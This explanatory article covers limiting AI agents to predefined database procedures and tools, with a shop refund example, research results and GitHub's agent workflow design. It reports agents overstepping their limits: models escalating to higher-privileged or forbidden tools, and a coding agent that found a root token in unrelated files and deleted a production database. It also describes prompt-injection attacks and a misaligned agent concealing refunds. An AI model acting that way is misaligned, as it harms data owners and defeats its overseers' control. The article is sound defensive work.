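# Restricting AI agents to predefined procedures: what it contains and where it leaks

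## What predefined procedures are and why they might contain an agent

A predefined procedure is an operation that people write and check in advance. A person, a program or an AI agent can then call it by name and fill in a few parameters, and the rest runs as written. Databases have worked this way for decades. Staff and applications call procedures that read or change tables they have no permission to access directly. Companies that deploy AI agents have a similar need, because an agent is useful only if it can act on real data, and nobody can fully predict what it will do with that data.

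Take an online shop whose AI agent answers customers, about 1,000 conversations a day. The shop's database holds 50,000 orders that are still open to a refund, worth $60 each on average. The shop could give the agent a database login and let it write its own queries. Instead it offers three procedures:

- `get_order(order_id)` returns the details of one order.
- `refund_order(order_id, amount)` pays money back on an order, at most $100 per call.
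- `send_message(order_id, text)` sends a message to the customer who placed the order.

The shop hopes this short list will limit the damage the agent can do, whatever goes on inside the model. Database administrators have long restricted people and programs in the same way for the same reason.

### Stored procedures and the permission to execute them

A relational database keeps its data in tables, and programs read, insert, update and delete rows by sending statements in a language called SQL. Table permissions are coarse, so someone who may update the orders table can usually change any order in it to any value the table accepts.

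A stored procedure is a predefined procedure kept and run inside the database. Its author writes the SQL statements and leaves gaps for the parameters. It is useful for security because permission to run it, which SQL calls EXECUTE, is separate from permission to use the tables beneath it. Oracle's *Managing Security for Definer's Rights and Invoker's Rights* describes a setup in which the administrator puts the tables and procedures together in a schema (a named area of the database with one owner), then grants users EXECUTE on the procedures and no permissions on the data. Users can then reach the tables only through the procedures. This works because an Oracle procedure runs by default with its owner's privileges (definer's rights), not its caller's (invoker's rights).

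*Packaging Permissions in Stored Procedures*, by the database specialist Sommarskog, demonstrates the effect in Microsoft's SQL Server. A test user named Michelle has no permissions on a table in which one column records who inserted each row. When she tries to insert a row directly under somebody else's name, SQL Server returns a permission error. She then successfully inserts a row by running a procedure, and the column reads "Michelle". The procedure accepts only an identifier and a piece of text, so she cannot enter another name. Plain permission to insert into the table would have let her do so.

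Sommarskog then transfers the table to a different owner, and the same call fails. When he transfers the procedure to that owner too, the call works again. This is because SQL Server skips the permission check on a table when the procedure and the table have the same owner, a mechanism called ownership chaining. Microsoft's *Customizing Permissions with Impersonation in SQL Server* describes the same pattern and warns that it fails when the owners differ or when the procedure builds its SQL at run time.

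Within an ownership chain, the database doesn't check the caller's rights to the table, so the administrator has to trust the procedure's code instead of the caller. If that code is careless, denying the caller permission on the table doesn't protect it. For example, if Michelle's procedure had taken the name as a third parameter and written it to the table, she could have blamed anyone she liked. The code matters just as much under definer's rights, because a parameter pasted into the text of a statement can rewrite the statement (SQL injection), which then runs with the owner's privileges.

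### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it can only advise, and the user has to carry out the steps by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a request in ordinary language, the model turns it into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan through tools.

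To enable tool calls, the builder gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a short structured request, such as `get_order` with an order number. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then requests another tool or replies to the user. The model only produces requests, and conventional code determines what happens to each one, so builders can hope to put a reliable check in that code.

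Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the parameters it expects, and the agent's software requests the list and sends calls. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them without a person choosing each one, though it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it doesn't restrict what a tool does. An MCP tool can be `get_order`, which is a predefined procedure because its behaviour is fixed, or a tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes, which is not.

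Stored procedures developed alongside conventional programs, in which the sequence of calls is in the source code, where a reviewer can read it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), points out that an agent works out its sequence of calls as it runs, from instructions mixed with whatever it has read along the way. Some of what it reads may come from people who want to harm the shop.

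That opens the way to prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction planted in material it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. He argues that comparing this to SQL injection is dangerous. A database can receive a statement and its data separately, so it never runs the data as part of the statement, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, including both the instructions and the CV. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

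Training has nonetheless made the attacks much harder. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attack on its model Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These are good results, but the shop should still not rely on them to protect its refund budget. If ten of its 1,000 daily conversations came from people as persistent as the testers, and the 2% rate carried over, an attack would succeed about every five days. The rate may not carry over, since the shop's set-up is different.

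OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives an example close to the shop. A human support worker who can issue refunds will sometimes fall for a lie, so employers train the worker and also have a computer system cap the refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the same job would have, and giving the agent those. Without such limits, the more an agent can do, the more harm a successful attack can cause. Writing about its browser agent, OpenAI notes that the agent can take many of the actions a user can take in a browser, so an attack could in principle forward private email, send money or delete files.

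Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an action-selector pattern, in which the model translates a request into one of a few predefined calls, or into a fixed SQL query with placeholders to fill in. The model never sees the results, so text in them cannot steer it. This is better protection than limiting the damage an injection can do. The shop's agent cannot work this way because it has to read an order before it can answer a question about it, and customers write part of what it reads. An injection may well succeed against this agent, so the three procedures have to limit what the attacker gains.

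### The protected subsystem

Stored procedures and restricted tools both follow a pattern that Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper defines a protected subsystem as a collection of programs and data in which only those programs, acting as caretakers, can access the data directly. Everyone outside can only call the programs at designated entry points.

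Their example is an instructor's grade book. Each student should be able to read only their own grades and a histogram of the class's grades. An assistant should be able to enter a new grade but not change it later without the instructor's approval. No combination of read and write permissions on the file can express these rules, but a caretaker program can enforce any rule that can be written as an algorithm. It can also record each request.

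Saltzer and Schroeder also applied the idea to borrowed programs, the use that bears most on AI agents. People run programs written by strangers, and an ordinary system lets such a program do everything its user can do. They proposed running it outside the user's own subsystem, so that it can reach the user's data only through the entry points. This limits the damage it can do whether the program "is malicious or malfunctions". A language model bought from a supplier is a borrowed program in this sense, but while an organisation could at least consider an expensive full audit of a conventional program, no reviewer can certify a large model by reading it line by line.

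The same paper sets out principles for designing such protection, two of which matter most for agents. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. If the shop's agent also has a database login that a developer left in its configuration, it can bypass the three procedures. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. The support agent doesn't need to change prices, so it gets no procedure for changing them.

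Two more of the principles explain why a short list of procedures is a sensible way to limit an agent. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access on permission rather than exclusion, since a mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block something, which people notice, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through unnoticed. They also recommend keeping the mechanism small, because ordinary use doesn't exercise the improper access paths, and errors there are found only by inspecting the code closely. Nobody does that for a huge program, but one person could check three short procedures carefully in an afternoon.

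Agents make the older principles harder to apply. Least privilege requires knowing what permissions a job needs, and Zhou and Zhang observe that this depends on the plan the agent picks. An agent that has to write a report might process the records locally or send them to an outside analysis service. It would need every permission it requested under either plan, but the local plan discloses far less. Complete mediation is also harder, because a single call can trigger effects in other tools, other agents and outside services. The shop avoids much of this difficulty by deciding in advance which operations exist, but this makes it less flexible.

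### The bound

An effect is a change to data, a disclosure of data or an action on an outside service that a call produces. The bound is the set of all effects that the worst possible caller could produce by calling the interface's procedures in any order, any number of times, with any parameters. Effects add up, so the set has to cover whole sequences of calls. For example, a refund that is harmless once may cause harm if it is repeated a thousand times.

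If the agent can affect the world only by calling the procedures, and the procedures work as intended, then everything the agent can bring about lies inside the bound. A reviewer can work out that bound from the procedures without knowing anything about the model. David C measures the impact of prompt injection in the same way, by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

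The approach is attractive because it puts the same bound on the harm an agent can do, whatever makes the agent misbehave. A mistaken agent misreads an order number and refunds the wrong customer. A hijacked agent refunds a customer because it followed a planted instruction. A misaligned agent, one whose training has left it with aims its owners did not intend, might issue refunds for reasons of its own and conceal them. People argue about how likely the last case is and how anyone would detect it, but the bound holds in all three cases because the agent can act only by calling the procedures. An honest mistake will seldom cause the worst harm the procedures allow, while a hostile agent will look for ways to cause it.

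The hope can fail in two quite different ways. Write *R* for the effects that callers can really obtain from the running system, *B* for the bound that the reviewer worked out, and *A* for the effects that the owner can accept. Containment needs

*R* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *A*.

If *R* is not inside *B*, there is a leak, and a caller gets effects that the procedures were supposed to rule out. If *B* is not inside *A*, the bound is too wide, and the procedures permit harm even when they all work as designed. Zhou and Zhang make nearly the same distinction between correctly stating what a user authorises and preserving it during execution.

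In one example of a leak, no single component malfunctions. A user permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. But the system then issues the agent a credential that permits it to send mail without those limits. The mail service checks only the credential, so it would deliver to Bob as well.

The shop has the opposite problem, because even with perfect code its procedures permit more than it probably intended. They do prevent the agent from changing a price, deleting the orders table or paying out $10,000 in one call. As described, though, `get_order` accepts any order number, so the agent can read any customer's order, and `send_message` accepts any text, so the agent can send those details to a different customer. The $100 cap applies to each call, and the 50,000 refundable orders are together worth $3 million. An agent that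 worked through the list could pay back most of that, or all of it if the procedure allows several calls on the same order.

No test for leaks would catch this, because each of those calls is permitted. The remedy is to narrow the procedures, which also limits the agent's usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns improve security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. If the shop lowered the cap to $20, the largest possible single refund would fall by four-fifths, but the agent could no longer refund a typical $60 order in one call, and a staff member would have to take over.

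## Choosing what each procedure may do

The shop's three procedures permit too much, so someone has to decide how narrow to make them. In the widest design, the model writes its own SQL. With a query builder, the model fills in a structured request (which table, which columns, which filter) and ordinary software writes the SQL. With fixed statements, a developer writes the SQL in advance and the model supplies only the parameters. In the narrowest design, the model picks an action from a list and never sees the result.

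| Interface | What the worst caller can do | Useful work it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Free SQL | Anything the database login permits, to every row at once | None that the login permits |
| Query builder | Read or change any row and field that the configuration exposes | Questions the builder has no form for, such as many that combine tables |
| Fixed statements with parameters | Run the written operations with any accepted values, as often as it likes | Anything nobody has written a statement for |
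| Selection from a list | Trigger any listed action | Also, any task in which the next step depends on a result |

The table describes typical cases, and the permissions behind an interface matter as much as its form. Letting an agent write any SQL through a login that can read only store opening hours is much safer than giving it a fixed procedure that deletes the orders table.

### Letting the model write the SQL

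An agent that can write any SQL is limited only by its login's permissions. If the shop's agent had a login that could read and update orders, a single statement could set every price to zero. Builders therefore often start by ruling out writes. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into PostgreSQL queries. The system puts the connection in read-only mode, so the database rejects any insert, update or delete the model writes, and it returns at most 50 rows by default. Read-only mode is surely more reliable than instructions in the prompt, as the paper says. A login without write permission would be safer still, because read-only mode is a setting that a caller who can send arbitrary SQL may be able to change.

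Procedures that only read data can also do a lot of harm. At 50 rows per query, a caller can copy all 50,000 refundable orders in 1,000 queries, which a program can send in minutes. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) points out that conventional access control may miss leakage that builds up over many queries, and that an agent's queries can use excessive computing resources.

Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (May 2026) argues against using model-written SQL on production data. (NL2SQL means "natural language to SQL".) It focuses on wrong answers that look right, because sensible permissions can prevent most of the dramatic failures, such as an agent deleting a database. A database's schema lists tables and columns but seldom includes the business rules. For example, the schema may show that salespeople belong to regions but not that a correct query must use only the latest version of each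 link between them. A model that doesn't know this will still return a number, and people may base decisions on it for months because a wrong number is harder to notice than a missing table.

The article has several other objections. The same question can produce different queries, so nobody can test them all in advance. Asking users to approve each query assumes they know SQL and the data, and overwhelmed users will approve bad queries. An inefficient query can slow a database that many other systems share. Table names and error messages can reveal information about the company, such as which business software it runs.

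The testing objection matters most for containment. A reviewer can read a fixed statement once and know what it does, but with generated SQL the reviewer can check only the login's permissions. The objection about wrong answers concerns accuracy and should weaken as models improve.

### Having software build the query

Microsoft's alternative, SQL MCP Server, is free and open source. It works with Microsoft's own SQL databases, PostgreSQL, MySQL and Azure Cosmos DB, according to an April announcement (Microsoft, 2026). An administrator lists the tables, views (saved queries that behave like tables) and stored procedures that agents may use, then sets which roles may perform which operations on which fields.

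This server builds all its SQL from the model's requests. In Microsoft's example, the request names a list of television actors, two fields to return, a filter for one series, a sort order and a limit of five rows. The server builds a SELECT statement from these parts and passes the series name to the database separately, as a bound parameter. The same request always produces the same SQL, so developers can test it.

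This makes the agent somewhat less flexible. Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* explains that the reading tool handles one table or view at a time and can't join tables. If the shop kept deliveries and complaints in separate tables, somebody would have to write a view or stored procedure that combined them before the agent could find customers with both a late delivery and an open complaint.

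The builder controls how the SQL is written, but only the permissions the administrator sets limit what the SQL can do. The server also has a general tool for updating records, which takes a row's key and the new values. If the agent's role could update every field of the orders table, the worst caller could put any value the table accepts into any field of any order. Changing every order would take 50,000 calls instead of one statement, but a program could easily make that many. Limits on reading are similarly weak, because the model chooses how many rows to request and receives a marker for fetching the next page.

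By default, every table, view and procedure in the configuration is available to agents unless the administrator excludes it. Microsoft says that companies already using Data API builder, the underlying software, get a working MCP server by upgrading. The existing role permissions still apply, but a developer may have written them for a website whose code sends only a few predictable requests. The shop should reread those permissions before an agent starts using them.

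An administrator can make the server much narrower, though. In a preview version, they can publish a stored procedure as a tool with its own name. The shop could publish `refund_order` this way and give the agent's role no permission to update the orders table.

### Writing the statement in advance

Google's MCP Toolbox, which also connects agents to databases, offers both wide and narrow tools. The documentation page *Tools* distinguishes prebuilt tools from custom ones. The prebuilt tool `postgres-execute-sql` runs any SQL the agent sends. Google considers such tools typically safe only with a developer in the loop, such as during prototyping or debugging, and calls arbitrary queries in production "highly dangerous". For a custom tool, a developer writes the SQL statement and the agent supplies values. One example looks up a flight by airline code and flight number and returns at most ten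 rows. A reviewer can see in a few seconds that even a malicious caller could only use it to look up flights.

A short list of tools can still give an agent broad access, because one of them may be able to run anything. Custom tools can be broad too. The same page shows one that takes the table and column names as parameters, so the agent can read any table the login can reach unless the developer restricts the allowed values. Google warns that template parameters like these are prone to injection.

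### Well-formed transactions

A procedure can be dangerous even when its statement is fixed, for example if it writes any refund it receives into any order it receives. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, offers a way to decide what a procedure should do. Clark and Wilson thought computer security had concentrated on military secrecy and neglected correct records, the main need of businesses.

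Clark and Wilson's model comes partly from double-entry bookkeeping, in which a clerk records every payment in two accounts and the books balance only if both entries are there. They used the term "well-formed transaction" for a change that keeps the records consistent in this way and happens either completely or not at all.

Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, summarise the model as nine rules. Five concern certification, which means that people satisfy themselves that:

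- a checking procedure can confirm that the data are valid and match the real world;
- each procedure that changes the data takes them from one valid state to another;
- the system separates duties, so that one person can't, say, both order goods and authorise payment for them;
- the system logs every operation;
- procedures check outside input and reject what they can't validate.

The system enforces the other four automatically. Users can change protected data only through the certified procedures, and each user can run only the procedures they are authorised to use. Users must prove who they are. Only a security officer can change the authorisations.

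The rule about valid states has a useful mathematical consequence. Call the set of valid states *V*. A procedure *T* passes certification if, for every state *s* in *V* and every parameter value *p* that a caller might send,

*T*(*s*, *p*) ∈ *V*.

If each procedure keeps valid data valid, then data that start out valid stay valid after any number of calls in any order. A reviewer can therefore certify the procedures one at a time, without having to predict an agent's sequence of calls. This assumes that simultaneous calls don't interfere with each other.

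Certifying a procedure and enforcing who may call it are separate duties. A database enforces access mechanically whenever it checks EXECUTE permission. Certification takes judgement, because someone who knows the business rules has to check the code against them. According to Katzke and Ruthberg's report, certification is generally much harder than enforcement, and the model is designed to minimise the rules that depend on it. In the report's example, an application's programmer shouldn't also be one of its users in production. By the same logic, an agent that calls `refund_order` shouldn't write or approve it.

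Suppose the shop's orders table has one column for the amount paid and another for the amount refunded, and a nightly program pays customers any increase in the refunded amount. If the agent had permission to run its own UPDATE statements, it could enter a refund of $10,000 on a $60 order, or on all 50,000 orders, and the program would pay. The agent could also hide a refund by resetting the column to zero afterward. The database would accept these changes because the new values are all valid numbers.

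A well-formed `refund_order` would instead do the following:

1. Lock the order, so that two simultaneous calls can't both read the old refund total.
2. Stop unless the customer's payment has cleared.
3. Stop unless the amount is above zero and at most $100.
4. Stop if the amount plus all earlier refunds would exceed what the customer paid.
5. Record the refund and the new total together, or change nothing.
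6. Log the call.

The lower limit in step 3 is easy to forget. A procedure that checked only for "at most $100" would accept a refund of minus $60. That would lower the recorded total and allow a second refund on an order the shop had already refunded.

These checks prevent any customer from getting back more than they paid. A worst-case caller could still refund all 50,000 orders, for $3 million in total, because the database remains valid even when every customer has been refunded. Clark and Wilson's model keeps the records correct, but it doesn't prevent valid refunds from ruining the shop.

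The procedure can also check a fact that the agent can't change, which narrows it further. The shop could allow refunds only on orders whose parcel the warehouse has scanned as returned. If 1,000 orders were in that state at any one time, a caller could pay out at most about $60,000, all of it to customers who had sent their goods back. The agent could then no longer refund someone whose parcel never arrived, so staff would have to handle those cases.

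### Withholding the results from the model

Even with carefully designed procedures, the agent can call the wrong one. For example, a customer might hide an instruction in a delivery note. When `get_order` returns the note, the model may follow the instruction and call `refund_order`.

The action-selector pattern prevents this because software sends each result straight to the user, so the delivery note never reaches the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the model in this pattern to a "switch" statement, which selects one of several branches in a conventional program.

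The pattern removes much of what makes a model useful. In a case study of a file-sorting assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that the pattern moves most of the work to the people who design the commands and mostly loses the model's ability to search by meaning. In another, a furniture shop's chatbot compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs the one that matches, so it would wrongly block a reasonable request that no developer had anticipated. Less strict patterns, such as plan-then-execute, let the model see results but fix the list of actions beforehand.

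Withholding results also doesn't shrink the bound, because the model still reads the user's message, and in a shop the user may be the attacker. The furniture chatbot is secure only if every request on the list is safe to execute, no matter who asks. The shop could still use the pattern for part of its traffic. A selector could handle "Where is my parcel?" by having software send the tracking page, and pass on only the conversations in which the model has to read an order.

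### Offering narrow and wide tools together

If a builder keeps a wide tool as a fallback for tasks the narrow ones can't do, the agent can do everything the wide tool allows. The builder might hope that the agent will seldom use it, and there is now some evidence on how often agents do.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and computing infrastructure. Each task came with six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two AI models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers removed doubtful cases. As an illustration, the paper describes a calendar question that a calendar reader can answer, while a broader tool would also give access to email and files.

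The researchers made calls to the lower-privileged tools fail with temporary errors, such as lost connections. They counted how often a model used a higher-privileged tool within five turns while it still had a suitable lower-privileged one to try. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 64.9% of tasks and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 55.9%. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. On the database tasks alone, the rate ranged from 1.2% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 67.5% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

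GPT-5.2 picked higher-privileged tools more often after lower-privileged ones failed. It picked one straight away in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 after trying one lower-privileged tool and in 35 after trying two. Extra instructions in the prompt helped, but less once calls began to fail. Safety training against harmful requests didn't reliably reduce the use of unnecessary privileges. In one Qwen model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessary privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at avoiding unnecessary privileges worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%.

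These rates won't carry over directly to a deployment, since the tools were simulated and the researchers caused the errors on purpose. Newer models may also do better. But nobody was attacking these agents, and the tasks gave them no need for the extra privileges. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily conversations ran into similar errors, the agent would use the wide tool about every other day even at a rate of 1.2%. An attacker who had hijacked the agent would choose the wide tool. The shop should leave that tool out and have the agent pass the conversation to a person when the narrow ones keep failing.

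### The case for wide interfaces

Fixed procedures take a lot of work to maintain, and they don't cover questions nobody foresaw. The web hosting company Vercel has an internal agent, d0, that answers staff questions about company data. Vercel used to write a separate function for each metric, but it now lets d0 query its data warehouse directly through a read-only schema.

Qu reports in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* that the old version of d0 had 17 specialised tools, and that the team spent more time maintaining them and the surrounding code than improving the agent. The new version has two tools, one that runs shell commands in an isolated environment and one that executes SQL. The new version answered all five test questions, while the old one answered four, and the average time fell from 275 seconds to 77.

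Five questions are too few to show much about accuracy, though the gain in speed is large. A bigger problem with treating this as evidence against narrow procedures is that the old list of 17 tools already included one that executes SQL. Most of the tools Vercel removed helped the model look up tables, plan queries and check syntax. The comparison suggests that such help can hinder a capable model, but it provides little evidence about the drawbacks of restricting what an agent can reach. Qu also credits Vercel's well-documented data definitions and warns that an agent with messy ones would just produce wrong queries faster.

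Many database questions may be predictable enough to answer with predefined queries. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, collected 20,489 queries over 376 databases and reduced them to templates by removing the names and values. They found that 140 templates covered half of the queries, and 605 covered 70%. The two most common were finding the rows in which a column equals a given text and counting the rows in a table. They conclude that templates could be safer, cheaper and easier to audit than having a model write SQL.

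Rarer queries are harder to cover with templates. Covering 90% of the queries took 2,565 templates, and the remaining 2,050 or so needed another 2,022, nearly one each. The queries also came mostly from research benchmarks, and a model wrote some of them for the study, so real users may ask different things. The templates leave table and column names blank, but a fixed procedure has to fill them in, so one template could turn into dozens of procedures. The study therefore supports query builders, which also leave those names open, more than it supports a short list of fixed statements.

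Wide interfaces make the most sense for exploring data and the least for changing it. Analysts ask new questions every day, but a shop needs only a few ways to pay out money, and those seldom change. Microsoft also accepts model-written SQL for exploration and for developers working without production data. The shop could let an internal agent write SQL against a nightly copy of the orders, with names and addresses removed, and keep the customer-facing agent to its three procedures. When that agent can't fulfil a request, it can log the request and pass it to staff. If the same request keeps coming up, a developer can write a fourth procedure and have a colleague certify it.

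## Making the procedures the only route to the data

Suppose the shop has rewritten `refund_order` so that it pays only for parcels the warehouse has scanned as returned. That check protects nothing if the agent can also change the orders table directly. The agent might still have a table permission that a developer granted during testing and forgot, or it might be able to read a file containing the website's database password. If it also has a shell (a tool that runs any command on the machine) or an open network connection, it can use that password or contact the payment company itself. Each of these routes adds effects to *R* (what callers can really obtain) that the reviewer never counted in *B*.

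PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database through a route like this on 24 April 2026. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found an API token with root-level privileges, and deleted the database along with its backups.

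The hosting company, Railway, gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent instead called an older API endpoint, which deleted data immediately with no option to undo. Railway recovered the database and then gave API deletions the same 48-hour window, but an agent that finds such a token can still do everything else the token permits.

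### Revoking direct access

In a database, the remedy is to revoke every permission on the tables and grant only EXECUTE on the procedures. Microsoft's *Managing permissions with stored procedures in SQL Server* recommends this and lists the routes that administrators tend to leave open. Every user belongs to a role called `public`, so any table permission granted to `public` also applies to the agent's login. Members of the `sysadmin` and `db_owner` roles can access everything. If a developer adds the agent's login to `db_owner` to get past an error during set-up, revoking its table permissions afterwards won't restrict its access. Microsoft also recommends keeping the `guest` account disabled, because it lets anonymous users connect.

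PostgreSQL's *Privileges* explains that only the owner and superusers can use a new table, but everyone can run a new function or procedure until its owner revokes that right. If a developer at the shop writes a `cancel_all_orders` function for the warehouse, the agent's login can call it too. In Conway and Zwettler's *PG16.1 security breach?*, Zwettler reports that a newly created role could immediately run a function without any grant. Judging by its name, the function changes who owns a database. Conway, a PostgreSQL contributor, replied with the documented fix, which is to create the function and set its permissions in one transaction so that it is never open to everyone.

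For the shop, that would look roughly like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
CREATE FUNCTION refund_order(...) ... ;
REVOKE ALL ON orders FROM PUBLIC, shop_agent;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION refund_order FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION refund_order TO shop_agent;
COMMIT;
```

For this to work, the function has to run with definer's rights, and the agent needs its own login. If the agent shares a login with the website, and the website updates the orders table directly, revoking the table permission would break the website, so the permission will probably stay.

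These commands also restrict access only to the database. If `refund_order` pays customers through an outside company, an agent with the key to that company's service could move money without calling the procedure, and database permissions would not prevent it.

### Listing the permitted tools in the prompt

Some builders list the permitted tools in the agent's prompt and tell the model to use no others, instead of enforcing permissions in software. The model may well comply, but if it calls another tool, the call still goes through.

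*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models comply, using 507 tool descriptions modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub. In each of the 200 tasks, the most relevant tool was one the agent had no authority to use. Some tasks asked for the forbidden operation outright, and others implied it, claimed special authority or led up to it with a harmless request. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an agent authorised only for analytics to issue an urgent $5,000 refund.

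Each model attempted the tasks three times. The first time, it received the full list of tools with no guidance. The second time, it received the same list with a prompt that named the permitted tools and forbade the rest. The third time, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tool servers) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The figures are the share of tasks in which the model picked a forbidden tool.

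| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools named in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports the 48–68% range for models explicitly told not to use the tools, but the results show that it belongs to models given no guidance. The middle column is the relevant one for a builder who relies on the prompt. Even the 4% rate is too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 4% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts.

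This small study by one independent researcher tested three smaller models with a single prompt template. The set-up forced the models to call a tool on every task, so they couldn't decline. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the prompt to guide the models, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The rates from the forced set-up therefore probably overstate how often a good model would misbehave in practice, and newer models may do better, but the prompt is still not an access control.

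The zeros in the last column follow from the setup, since a model choosing from a list can't choose a tool that isn't on it. Shortening the list isn't enough by itself, because a hijacked model could write the name of a tool it was never shown. Uppala's proxy therefore checks the agent's authority again when the call arrives. Its median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds, negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. The proxy doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, an agent that passes the job to another agent with broader permissions, or an agent that misuses the tools it is allowed to call.

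Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, also tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their company's product, Skilder, groups tools into roles, and an agent can call only the tools in roles that its session is allowed to take on. They ran 13 tasks with six models, using a simulated authorisation layer instead of the live product.

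In one task, a user gets ordinary support and then demands that the agent delete test accounts, claiming that a manager has approved it verbally. When the agents had every tool in one flat list, a destructive call ran in 23 of 60 trials. When Skilder confined the session to the support role, no destructive call ran. The researchers also tried a coordinator that passed work to specialist agents, and a destructive call ran in 3 of 60 trials. When they removed the administrator from the list of specialists, that fell to zero. The improvement came from putting the tool out of reach, which a builder can do without Skilder.

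Another task resembles the shop's problem. A user demands a $1,200 refund, but the support role may pay at most $500 per call, so the agent should escalate the request without paying anything. With the flat list, which had no cap, agents issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. Under Skilder, no refund above $500 went through, but in nine trials the agent paid $500 even though the customer hadn't agreed to accept that amount instead. Those nine payments would have cost the shop $4,500.

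Testing with a well-behaved model can miss this sort of exposure. In a third task, which tempted agents to export a customer's personal data, Opus 4.7 behaved correctly in all ten trials with the flat list, but the six models together did so in only 12 of 60. A builder who tested only Opus might conclude that the exposed tools were harmless and then switch to a cheaper model.

In one task, company policy allowed a refund only after the customer had declined two other offers. A guard outside the model cut premature refunds from 9 of 30 trials to none with the flat list, and from 5 to none with Skilder, but it didn't always help agents finish their work. Successful trials rose from 20 to 27 with the flat list but fell from 25 to 24 with Skilder, because some models didn't recover after the guard refused a call. The shop should expect some conversations to stall this way and have staff ready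 to take them.

### How GitHub separates requests from writes

GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories, has built a product around this kind of enforcement. People report problems in a repository as issues and propose code changes as pull requests. A service called GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for the repository. Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, lets AI agents do some of those jobs, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation.

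The agent has to read issues, and on a public project strangers can write them. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains why an ordinary Actions job is a bad place for such an agent. Everything in the job shares one virtual machine, with credentials in files and settings that every process can see. GitHub therefore assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and splits the work up:

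1. The workflow's author lists the kinds of write the agent may request, such as creating an issue. A compiler turns the list into tools for the agent and separate jobs for the writes.
2. The agent runs with read-only permission. It reads the repository through one MCP server and requests writes through another.
3. When the agent calls `create_issue`, the second server checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file as a line of structured data. It reports success to the agent, although no issue exists yet.
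4. When the agent has finished, its job uploads the file. In a separate job with no write permission, another AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and the workflow stops if it finds any.
5. A write job downloads the file, checks the requests and carries them out. A job that only creates issues gets permission to write issues and no permission to change code.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the checks. The software validates the structure of each request, enforces the limit on the number of requests, cleans the text and filters its links. It then confirms that the agent may write to the chosen repository and resolves any references to other items. If a request fails at any step, the software must not send it to GitHub.

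GitHub says it aims for the agent to hold no secrets, but the specification lets the agent's process have a read-only token. Anyone who stole that token could read what the agent can read but couldn't change anything.

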